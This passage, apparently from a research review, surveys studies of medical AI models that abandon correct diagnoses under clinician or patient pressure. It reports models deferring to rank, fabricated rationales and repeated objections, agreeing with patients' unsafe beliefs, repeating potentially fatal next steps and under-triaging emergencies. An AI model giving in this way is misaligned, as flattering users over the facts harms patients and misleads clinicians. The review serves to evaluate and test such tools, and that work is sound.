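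GPT-4o distinguished good reasons from bad ones to some extent, since valid rationales succeeded three times as often as fabricated ones. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the valid rationales came from the question's published explanation and a model wrote the fabricated ones, so the two may differ in length, style and quality as well as truth. A human expert arguing sincerely for a wrong diagnosis might be more or less persuasive than the model's fabricated rationales.

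Given these rates and the formula for the change in accuracy, bare opinions improve GPT-4o's accuracy unless doctors give mistaken opinions on its right answers more than about seven times as often as they give valid opinions on its wrong answers. For opinions with rationales, that break-even ratio is only about 1.3. Well-argued corrections can therefore do much more good than bare opinions, but only if the doctors who argue are usually right.

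Earlier and much weaker models showed a similar pattern. In *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, Sayin, Minervini and colleagues (2024) gave three small open models 445 yes-or-no biomedical questions along with a simulated physician's answer. When the physician was always wrong but gave no reasons, a Mistral model was still right 85% to 95% of the time, depending on the order of the example conversations in the prompt. Adding a plausible false explanation cut its accuracy to between 50% and 60%. For Meditron, a medical model, changing only the order of the examples moved accuracy from 99% to 4% when the physician argued for the wrong answer. A maker that rearranges its prompt may therefore change the correct-to-wrong rate without changing the model.

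### How easy the persuasion was

The title of Zhu's paper says that AI can be "easily persuaded", which fits some of these results much better than others. When a single doctor disagreed once after the model had answered, without giving reasons, each of the three models abandoned fewer than 4% of its right answers, whether or not the doctor named a wrong alternative. GPT-4o was also hard to correct. A doctor who offered the right answer without giving reasons or claiming authority failed to correct it four times out of five.

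Zhu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o kept its wrong answers because of the order of the options. They showed it its own wrong answer and the physician's right one, labeled by source, then swapped their order. It kept its own answer about 70% of the time in both orders. Removing the labels raised the wrong-to-correct rate only to 34.8%. With bare opinions, then, the bigger problem for GPT-4o was that it corrected too few of its wrong answers.

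Group opposition and fabricated rationales easily change models' answers. So does a perfect track record, though deferring to one makes sense. Group opposition had large effects on all three models, but the evidence on rationales comes only from GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the three. Only GPT-4o was tested with groups that name a wrong answer, personal characteristics such as gender, and ten rounds of repeated pressure. We can't assume that Claude Sonnet 5 would abandon 31.2% of its right answers when given a fabricated rationale, as GPT-4o did, or that it would do better.

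The model's stated confidence is a poor warning sign. In another GPT-4o experiment, the team varied the risk of the case and the strength of the evidence. When the risk was high, confidence in the evidence was 95% and the physician had a perfect record, the physician's opinion still overturned 15.6% of GPT-4o's right answers. GPT-4o then reported an average confidence of 91.5 out of 100 for wrong decisions and 92.0 for right ones. A valid rationale widened the gap between right and wrong decisions; when an attending physician gave it, the gap grew from 2.1 to 11.5 points. A doctor looking at one answer could hardly use even the larger gap to spot an error.

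### A list that leaves out the right diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues came closer to use on a ward, where nobody gives the tool five options to choose from, by using 61 Case Records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of hard diagnoses. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers, and ran every case 20 times in each condition.

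The researchers first gave the model the case alone, and it produced a ranked list of three to seven diagnoses with suggested next steps. In the expert condition, they also gave it a clinician's list that included the right diagnosis and sensible next steps. In the misleading condition, they removed the right diagnosis from that list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose.

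The expert's list made the right diagnosis more likely to appear in the model's list in every configuration, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting to 44.2 for a version of Qwen3. Some of this gain is copying, because the model had just read a list containing the right diagnosis. The model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

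The misleading list lowered scores by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, with the right diagnosis appearing in 26.8% of its lists instead of 56.6%. Llama 3.3 dropped 17.2 points and GPT-5 without reasoning dropped 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting did not drop at all.

The clinician in this experiment left the right diagnosis off the list but never argued against it, and this omission was enough to remove it from many of the models' lists. Dissection is likewise missing from the emergency department's note "58M, chest pain, likely reflux".

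Lists from real clinicians had a similar effect in some cases. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o 25 submissions from an earlier trial, all from doctors who had missed the diagnosis. In three of the five cases covered, GPT-4o still listed the right diagnosis every time. In the fourth, the rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in the fifth it fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. An average over many cases can hide one in which the tool almost always misses the same diagnosis as the doctor.

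The average loss of 5.4 points may also be too low for new patients. Some of the journal's cases appeared before the models' training data ended, so a model might recall the published answer and keep it. Lopez and colleagues report that no model did significantly better on the older cases, but their supplementary table shows all four Claude Sonnet 4.5 configurations doing so in the misleading condition. With extended reasoning off, that model's rate on older cases barely changed after the misleading list, from 74.8% to 75.8%, while its rate on newer cases fell from 66.0% to 58.5%. Other models showed smaller or inconsistent differences. Real patients are not in the training data, so the figure for newer cases is a better guide to how a model would perform on a ward.

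### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading lists also included steps that could harm a patient. In a case of pernicious anemia, in which the body fails to absorb vitamin B12, they included starting high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets. Clinicians rated each step's potential harm on a World Health Organization scale and identified 246 harmful steps. When two clinicians rated the same step, they agreed 78.1% of the time. When they disagreed, the researchers used the more severe rating.

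| Potential harm | 21 configurations: repeated at least once in 20 runs | 21 configurations: repeated in more than half of runs | GPT-4o: at least once | Gemini 3 Pro, high setting: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated dangerous steps less often than mild ones, which suggests that they screened the clinician's proposals to some degree. GPT-4o screened them much less, repeating 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once and 29.6% in more than half of its runs.

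The "at least once" figures overstate the risk in a single consultation, because each model had 20 chances to repeat a step. They also include steps the model would have proposed anyway. For example, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mild steps at least once, but the misleading list raised the share of harmful steps in an average run by no more than 0.51 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the corresponding rise was 34.2 points. A maker who reports only how often a tool's output contains harmful steps combines the tool's own bad advice with bad advice it picked up from the doctor, although the two have different causes and probably need different repairs.

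### Conformist and dogmatic models

Lopez and colleagues next took runs in which the model's list included the right diagnosis, and asked the model to pick one final diagnosis. The clinician then gave five reasons for a different one. This was the right diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, and otherwise a plausible alternative that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss.

| Model | Wrong-to-correct rate | Correct-to-wrong rate |
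|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, standard version | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The study calls the models at the top of the table conformist and those at the bottom dogmatic. GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so a doctor could not use its agreement to judge who was right. The reasoning version of Qwen3 rejected almost any argument, so even a doctor with a valid correction would almost never have changed its answer.

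A model that rarely changes its answer may still be poor at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. The gap between the two rates roughly measures this ability. It is about 41 points for GPT-5 without reasoning, about 20 for GPT-5 with reasoning, 5 for Qwen3's reasoning version and 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 with reasoning is much safer against a mistaken doctor than GPT-5 without it, but it also refuses most valid corrections.

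In 20 of the 21 model configurations, arguments for diagnoses that experts took seriously succeeded more often than arguments for diagnoses that the findings contradicted or that no expert would have listed. GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the arguments for diagnoses in that last group.

### Why the two studies disagree about rationales

A wrong opinion with a rationale attached overturned 31.2% of GPT-4o's right answers in Zhu's experiment and 97.0% in Lopez's. The harder alternatives in the journal cases account for only part of the difference, because GPT-4o also accepted most arguments for diagnoses that no expert would have considered.

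The format of the question is a likely cause. A multiple-choice test keeps the right answer visible among the options throughout the exchange, while in an open-ended case the model has only its own earlier list and what the clinician has just written. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong advice on open-ended cases, then repeated the test with advice that named both the wrong diagnosis and the right one without favoring either. Across three models, final accuracy was 7.9 to 56.3 points higher with the neutral advice, which supports this explanation.

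The rationales also differed. GPT-4o wrote Zhu's, making the best case it could for whichever wrong option came next. A medical student wrote Lopez's from the findings in the case, and an experienced clinician reviewed them. In one, the student argues for a rare immune anemia from the patient's real blood results and enlarged spleen. The conclusion is wrong, but those findings are stated correctly, so the model can't refute the argument by checking the record. Lopez's models were also described as collaborators in their instructions, and they had already seen an expert's list that often included the alternative the clinician later argued for. Neither team varied these features separately, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

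The studies differ on whether a rationale makes a clinician's wrong opinion more or less persuasive, and by how much. Zhu's results suggest that it makes the opinion more persuasive. Lopez and colleagues found the same in GPT-5 without reasoning, which changed 45.7% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave a rationale for an alternative and 16.5% when the clinician only stated one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite effect, changing 42.9% with a rationale and 73.9% without. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a weaker version of this pattern, at 33.9% and 44.2%, which disappeared at its larger reasoning settings.

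Lopez and colleagues suggest that these models examine a stated argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment. Their experiments do not test this explanation. The prompt could also have caused the difference. It required a step-by-step explanation of the final diagnosis even when the clinician gave no reasons, so a model with no argument to criticize may have generated its own argument for the clinician's view.

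*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that, in conversations with simulated patients, a patient who only disagreed changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed an alternative. Naming a diagnosis is not the same as giving reasons for it, but in both studies the less informative objection had the larger effect.

The findings seem to conflict partly because the teams tested different models. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of rationales only on GPT-4o, not on Claude Sonnet 5, the model most likely to show the same reversal as Sonnet 4.5. A supplier whose product runs on a Claude model should test both a curt assertion, such as "this is reflux", and a carefully argued objection, without assuming that the argued one is the harder test.

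### Results on later models

Partial replications exist, though mostly on small models. In November 2026, Fang and colleagues tested seven models on 1,035 cases without answer options. Each model gave a diagnosis and then received the same wrong suggestion, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbors with no medical training. Every model's final accuracy was lower after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbors', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the team ran a control on GPT-5-mini in which only the source changed. The gap was smaller, but final accuracy was still lower after the clinicians' advice (64.9%) than after the neighbors' (71.8%).

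That agrees with Zhu's finding about rank, as does *Who Endorsed It?* (2026). In that study, an endorsed answer had steadily more influence as the endorser's rank rose from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, whether the answer was right or wrong. Models built to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

Fang and colleagues also found a group effect. They described a panel of five clinicians split between the right diagnosis and a wrong one, and accuracy rose with each extra vote for the right one. In an exploratory run of 50 cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 62.0% with one correct vote to 96.0% with four. This experiment fills part of the gap in Zhu's group test because it includes right majorities as well as wrong ones. Models use the vote count, which helps when most of the clinicians are right.

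The most troubling result in *ROUNDS* for buyers of specialized products is that the adviser's identity affected medical models more than general-purpose ones. On one large set of exam cases, the four models with medical training scored 20.2 to 37.7 points lower after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbors', compared with 4.5 to 14.5 points for the three general-purpose models. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one in 30.9% of all cases after the clinicians' advice but in only 1.2% after the neighbors'. However, *The Patient Is Always Right?* reports that medical training makes models less likely to change their diagnosis when a patient objects. Both findings could be true if medical training makes a model more likely to follow clinicians in particular, but this is a guess because Fang and colleagues did not compare the same model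 before and after medical training. A supplier who claims that medical training protects its product should at least show results from tests in which clinicians try to change the model's answers.

Evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is thin, and none of these persuasion experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis and clinical actions, allows a rough comparison between those models and the ones that were tested. Claude Sonnet 5 reached the right diagnosis in 87.4% of the benchmark's cases, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82.3%. Zhu's results for Claude Sonnet 5 therefore describe a model that diagnoses about as well as current flagships, yet three physicians who gave no argument overturned 39.8% of its right answers. A maker that builds on GPT-6 Astra or Claude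 Opus 5.5 will have to measure the correct-to-wrong rate itself.

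## Checking whether the answer survives repeated pressure

A doctor who disagrees with the tool may well say so more than once. In Zhu's experiments, one bare objection from one doctor overturned fewer than 4% of right answers, but that is reassuring only if the doctor doesn't object again. In multi-turn tests, the tester lets the model answer, usually keeps only the cases it got right, and then challenges it several times in the same conversation, recording the answer after each challenge. The challenges contain no new facts about the patient.

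The correct-to-wrong rate in these tests can count right answers that became wrong at any point, or only those that were wrong at the end. The two rates differ when a model switches to a wrong answer and later returns to its first one. A doctor arguing for reflux will probably stop typing once the tool agrees, so the rate that counts any change is often closer to what would happen in the emergency department.

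### Ten rounds of the same objection

For each of the 216 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Zhu and colleagues sent it the same objection ten times. They used five versions of the objection. Four told the model it was wrong and differed only in the opening sentence, and the fifth named a wrong answer.

| Repeated message | Right answers that changed at least once | Wrong after round ten | Changes per affected case |
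|---|---|---|---|
| States disagreement with the diagnosis | 22.7% | 13.4% | 3.9 |
| Claims to be a physician | 9.7% | 6.9% | 2.9 |
| Claims to be the senior or chief physician | 8.3% | 6.0% | 3.7 |
| Says that other physicians all agree | 15.7% | 13.9% | 1.9 |
| Names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 15.9% | 1.1 |

The last column is the average number of changes divided by the share of cases that changed at all. Disagreement alone changed the most answers, but GPT-4o switched back and forth, about four times in each affected case. When the doctor named a wrong answer, fewer cases changed and almost none changed back.

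Zhu and colleagues describe the changes after bare disagreement as short-lived because GPT-4o departed from its original answer in only 1.03 of ten rounds on average. That average includes the 77% of cases in which its answer never changed. In the other cases, it was wrong for about four and a half rounds on average, and roughly three in five of those cases ended with a wrong answer. When the doctor named a wrong answer, GPT-4o was wrong for more than six rounds.

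The first change of answer came between the fourth and sixth rounds on average, so a test of two or three rounds would miss many changes. When the doctor named a wrong answer only once, at most 1.4% of right answers changed, compared with 16.0% over ten rounds. Few doctors would object ten times on their own, but objections could add up if a resident, an attending physician and a specialist all typed into the same conversation.

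In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o was less likely to change its answer when the user claimed a medical title than when the user simply disagreed. This is surprising because senior titles had made single messages more persuasive. The wording may explain the difference, since the message without a title expresses disagreement twice, while the messages with a title use one of their two sentences to state it. The experiment was run only on GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether newer models change their answers in the same way.

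### Pressure that builds

Real arguments tend to escalate. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) built MED-STRESS, a test that challenges a model three times, more strongly each time. They ran it on nine models, using four scripts and 800 questions from four medical question sets.

In the mildest script, the user only asks the model to check its answer again. In the authority script, a senior attending physician first suspects an error. The Chief of Medicine then cites 30 years of experience and suggests that the model defer. Finally, the Chief orders the model to switch to a named wrong answer and threatens to report it. In the logic script, the user insists that the findings contradict the diagnosis, and in the safety script, the user warns that the patient could die of something else.

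| Script | GPT-4o: average loss of right answers over challenges one and two | GPT-4o: loss after challenge three |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check | 7% | 16.2% |
| Safety | 28% | 58.1% |
| Logic | 33% | 63.1% |
| Authority | 45% | 96.2% |

The middle column is derived from the three-challenge averages that Xiao and colleagues report. The final figures don't isolate the effect of rank, because by the third challenge the authority script has also named a wrong answer, given an order and made a threat, none of which the re-check script does. The middle column allows a fairer comparison, since neither script names an alternative in the first two challenges. Over those two challenges, GPT-4o still lost about 45% of its right answers under senior pressure, compared with 7% when asked to re-check.

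In Zhu's ten rounds, GPT-4o changed only 8.3% of its right answers when the user claimed to be a senior or chief physician, so claiming seniority probably wasn't enough by itself to change the model's answers in Xiao's study. Zhu's chief said only that the model was wrong, while Xiao's chief also called the presentation atypical for the diagnosis and told the model to align with the chief's judgment. A maker who tests only "I am the consultant and you are wrong" may get a much better result than one who tests messages like those an impatient consultant actually writes.

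The correct-to-wrong rate after the third challenge varied widely among the nine models. Averaged over the four scripts, it was 7.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 58.5% for GPT-4o and about 98% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a rate of 13.8%, compared with 34.9% for the same company's V3.2. But the rate was 92.8% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model that also reasons.

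Xiao and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly with matching reasoning. GPT-4o therefore abandoned correct answers to easy questions, which makes its failures more worrying. This selection also raised its initial accuracy to 97.9%. The paper contrasts high initial accuracy with poor resilience as evidence that knowledge does not protect a model against pressure, but for these three models the high accuracy partly results from the question selection.

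### Alternatives offered without pressure

A doctor can lead the tool to change its answer without disagreeing with it. For example, a doctor thinking aloud might ask whether the chest pain could be reflux, then a strained muscle, then an inflamed heart lining. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this kind of conversation on 17 models with three sets of clinical questions. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later message offered another wrong answer and asked the model whether it would stick with its choice or switch. The messages were neutrally worded and included no claims of authority.

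The model scores a point only if it keeps the right answer to the end, so small risks of switching add up. A model with a 90% chance of resisting each of three offers to switch will resist all three only 73% of the time. Most models scored lower on this test than when they saw all the options at once. On difficult cases from JAMA journals, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 52.5%, while the newer GPT-5.2's fell only from 78.5% to 76.2%.

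In another version, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep rejecting what follows.

| Model and questions | Kept the right answer to the end | Kept "none of the above" to the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, US licensing-exam questions | 89.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2, JAMA cases | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, US licensing-exam questions | 80.0% | 41.0% |
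| GPT-4o, JAMA cases | 52.5% | 19.2% |
| Average of 17 models, US licensing-exam questions | 41.0% | 25.0% |

Guo and colleagues also report how far the "none of the above" rates fell from a baseline with all the options shown at once, but the baseline column in their table repeats the accuracy figures from the other experiment, so comparing the final rates is safer.

The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness makes models accept suggestions too readily. The task itself is another possible explanation. When a model has chosen the right diagnosis, it can check whether each new suggestion explains the patient's findings as well as that diagnosis does. When it has chosen "none of the above", it has no diagnosis to compare against and must reject each suggestion on its own merits. Exam questions also nearly always include a right answer, so a model that has learned this pattern may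 treat a later suggestion as likely to be correct.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether models recognize the right answer when it is offered late. After a model chose "none of the above", they offered it either the right answer or another wrong one. GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 89% to 93% of the time, depending on the question set, and a wrong one 4% to 21% of the time. GPT-4o accepted right answers about as often, but on one set it also accepted 53% of the wrong ones. Qwen3 32B accepted both close to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Those results could reflect trouble with the task format as much as a tendency to please the user.

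The emergency tool's equivalent of "none of the above" is that the note doesn't yet support any diagnosis. Guo's results suggest that the tool may switch from this answer more easily than from a firm diagnosis. Doctors will often need this answer early in an assessment, when they have few results and are considering several diagnoses.

### Yes-or-no questions and open cases

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models were mostly worse at defending clear answers than uncertain ones. They challenged ten models with four successive pushbacks: mild confusion, a misconception, a personal anecdote and open skepticism about AI. One set of questions had 897 case reports that called for a diagnosis in the model's own words. The other had 1,000 questions about research abstracts, each with the answer yes, no or maybe. The table counts every changed answer,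 whether it was initially right or wrong.

| Model | Open diagnostic cases: changed by the fourth pushback | Yes, no or maybe: changed by the fourth pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.3% | 85.7% |

All eight Google and OpenAI models changed far more answers on the yes-or-no questions than on the open diagnoses. The two Claude models changed most of their answers on both sets. Sonnet 4.5 changed 55.9% of its open diagnoses after the first pushback, which expressed only mild confusion.

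Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can defend an open diagnosis by elaborating on it, whereas each objection to a one-word answer directly targets one of only three positions. Scoring may also explain some of the gap. An open diagnosis counted as changed only if the new one contradicted or opposed it, but any move between yes, no and maybe counted. A model that moved from yes to maybe would therefore be scored as changing its answer, even if it expressed no more doubt than one that kept its open diagnosis and added "other causes remain possible".

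The result also seems to conflict with GPT-4o's much larger losses on Lopez's open cases than on Zhu's multiple-choice questions. But Lopez's clinician argued for a specific diagnosis, which Kim's instructions for writing the pushbacks did not require. An open diagnosis may be fairly stable unless the objector offers a convincing alternative.

On the yes-or-no questions, the OpenAI models also changed right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as badly calibrated confidence. Another possible cause is that many models chose "maybe" and stayed with it. If most of those answers were wrong, hedging alone would make wrong answers look more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

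### Patients who insist

Patients put pressure on consumer chatbots directly, and their wishes reach a clinician's tool when the doctor types them in. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency visits in which one model played the doctor and another played a patient who asked for something unnecessary: a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or opioids for a strained back. The patient kept asking through ten exchanges. The doctor model's instructions contained the relevant guideline and told it to be empathetic. The researchers ran 1,425 encounters with 19 doctor models.

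The rate at which doctor models gave in ranged from 0% of encounters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Each model had 75 encounters, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Across all 19 models, the rate was 44.0% for CT scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids.

GPT-5 gave in 17.3% of the time overall. It refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52.0% of the requests for CT scans. Peng and colleagues think models may resist requests for opioids more than requests for scans because the harms of opioids are immediate and widely discussed, while the harms of an unnecessary scan are delayed and easy to overlook. This is plausible, but each type of request came from a single written case, so the difference may depend on details of those three cases.

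The patient used one of five tactics, including fear, stories about friends and claims about published studies. The rates ranged only from 35.1% to 39.3% across the tactics, with no significant differences. The choice of model affected the rate far more. Every patient used some tactic, so the experiment cannot show whether the tactics worked better than repeating the request without one.

In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) looked at patients' beliefs as well as their requests. They wrote 600 five-message dialogues in which a user holds an unsafe belief, for example that a warning sign can wait, and tries to get the model to agree. A physician checked the safe position for each dialogue. The table pools the results for 20 models.

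| User's message | Answers that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2. Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3. Says friends or family think the same | 39.0% |
| 4. Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5. Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models clearly gave the safe answer in 84.3% of their first replies, so they usually had the relevant knowledge. Most of the increase in replies accepting the user's belief came after the second message, in which the user said that the risky behavior had caused no harm before. Acceptance fell after the third message, but this was not much of a recovery because 46.3% of those replies neither accepted nor rejected the belief.

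Joy and Farhan count a reply as unsafe if it includes warnings but still supports the belief. This standard is strict but sensible for a patient who wants to be told they can wait. The messages always came in the same order, so the results don't show whether articles persuade better than personal experience or only appeared to because they came later. Half the conversations also included an instruction to resist this kind of pressure, so the models' default behavior is somewhat worse than the figures in the table.

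Conversations about when to seek care were the most vulnerable, with at least one unsafe reply in 91.0% of them, compared with 82.1% of conversations about medication. This is a concern for emergency medicine, where the history often records that the patient is reluctant to be there.

A remark that plays down symptoms can affect the answer even in the first message. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions, and collected 960 responses. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It correctly recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department.

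When family or friends in a case minimized the symptoms, ChatGPT Health shifted toward less urgent advice, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If, for example, 5% of answers were not urgent enough without such a remark, an odds ratio of that size would raise the share to 38%. Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that in one asthma case, the tool mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

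OpenAI objected that the study does not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. The objection is fair for the 52% figure, since a real user might add details or answer follow-up questions, but it is weaker for the finding about relatives, which comes from comparing cases with and without the relative's remark. A note that reads "wife thinks it's just indigestion" could affect the emergency tool in much the same way, and the doctor would be right to record it.

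### Who objects and what they cite

The studies so far change several things at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of the user's professional rank from that of the evidence they cite. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Why LLMs Give In*. They tested five openly available models on 500 consumer health questions, running 1.2 million trials. In each trial a user made a false claim, either in the first question or after the model had answered correctly. The user was a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician and cited no source, one invented article or an invented expert consensus.

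Challenges from laypeople overturned 5.1% of correct answers, compared with 5.8% for nurses, 8.2% for medical students and 9.0% for physicians. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds that a model would give in were 2.62 times as high when the challenger was a physician as when the challenger was a layperson. These results broadly agree with Zhu's single-message results on rank, except on medical students. In Zhu they had the least influence of any clinician, while in Ping they had more than nurses and almost as much as physicians. Rank matters in most of these experiments, but testers can't assume that a challenger with a higher title always makes the test harder.

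Invented evidence had opposite effects depending on when it appeared. In a first question, it raised the rate at which models endorsed the false claim from 2.0% with no source to 3.1% with an invented consensus. After the model had answered, it lowered the rate at which models changed a correct answer to a wrong one from 8.7% to 5.7%. Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two models. When the user's claim came as a challenge, 24.1% of sentences assessed it, compared with 18.2% when it came in the first question. A separate challenge may give a model more opportunity to notice that a citation looks wrong. However, the evidence for this is only an association, and written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

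Not every model followed the pattern. One invented article increased Qwen2.5 72B's correct-to-wrong rate from 7.9% to 12.6%.

Zhu's fabricated rationales made GPT-4o more likely to give in even though it had already answered. But those rationales were clinical arguments about the patient's case, while Ping's users cited a source that the model could recognize as doubtful. A model may discount an unfamiliar journal article and still accept a fluent argument. In MedPRESS, citing outside material came just before a large rise in unsafe agreement, but the citation was always the fourth message, after three that had weakened the model's position. Ping's experiment is the best evidence on citations alone because it includes a condition with no evidence.

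### Larger models and different tests

A larger model is not always more resistant to pressure. Xiao and colleagues found that the small Qwen3 4B lost 19.6% of its right answers, while the larger Qwen3 30B lost 41.7%. The smaller model started with fewer right answers, so perhaps it kept only those in which it had the highest confidence. That can't fully explain the difference, because it also finished with more right answers, about 66% of all questions compared with 54%.

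Guo and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but not consistently better at defending the answer "none of the above". In MedPRESS, Llama's 70-billion-parameter models agreed with unsafe beliefs less often than the smaller Llama models, but Qwen3 32B did worse than Qwen3 14B. In Peng's experiments, GPT-5 gave in less often than GPT-5 mini, but the tiny GPT-4.1 nano gave in least often of the three. Models of different sizes often differ in training too, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of size. A maker who switches to a larger model from the same family should repeat the persuasion test before claiming an improvement.

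The choice of test can matter even more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in to Peng's patients, yet it changed 83.9% of its diagnoses under Kim's pushbacks. Peng's doctor model only had to keep applying a guideline in its instructions that addressed the exact request, whereas Kim's models had to defend diagnoses they had worked out themselves. Kim and colleagues also turned off Claude's extended reasoning and capped the length of its replies, which may have hurt its performance. The same model could therefore be very reliable at refusing unneeded antibiotics under a written policy but poor at defending a diagnosis of aortic dissection against a skeptical doctor.

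OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B shows a similar contrast. It gave up 0.4% of its right answers in Ping's multi-turn trials, but 34.9% of its replies in Joy and Farhan's MedPRESS agreed with an unsafe belief. Ping's trials each contained one challenge to a medical fact, while the MedPRESS dialogues each contained four rounds of pressure to approve of risky behavior. The MedPRESS figure also counts replies that mix warnings with support. GPT-OSS-120B also served as the judge in Ping's trials, so it graded its own answers. A supplier could accurately quote either figure, and a hospital would get a very different impression depending on which one it saw.

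Even within one test, Ping and colleagues found that the rate at which models gave in varied more between questions than between models. Models gave in on 16.6% of questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the 16.6% rate only to 13.7%. Doctors often raise these points when they argue about chest pain, for example that dissection is rare or that the patient is too young for it. A maker of the emergency tool should include such objections in its tests.

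## Checking for false statements in records, requests and advertisements

Text can mislead a model even when no one argues with the model. A discharge note may contain a wrong instruction, a request may assume something untrue, or a drug advertisement may appear before the case in the model's input. Testers can measure the effect of such text as they would measure the effect of an opinion in a note, by comparing the model's answers with and without it.

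### False recommendations in discharge notes

The largest such test is *Mapping LLM Susceptibility to Medical Misinformation*, which a team led by Mahmud Omar published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the team tested models with real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

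The team tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. Mount Sinai's announcement mentions only nine models, but a commentary in the same journal, reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, also gives 20. Overall, the models accepted false claims about 32% of the time. For discharge notes the rate was about 47%, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI's 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026). For the Reddit material it was 9%, according to the blog Science-Based Medicine.

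Models probably learn from their training text to treat clinical style as a mark of authority. Qualified staff write discharge notes, and most of the instructions in them are sound. Forum posts about home remedies are less reliable, and other users often dispute them. A model that trusts clinical prose more than forum posts will usually be right, but it will also tend to trust a false line in a clinical note.

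The gap between 47% and 9% does not prove this explanation, because the claims differed as well as the style. By Mount Sinai's account, the notes contained newly invented recommendations and the Reddit set contained common myths, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same claims in a different tone. A model has probably seen many rebuttals of the common myths and none of the invented recommendations.

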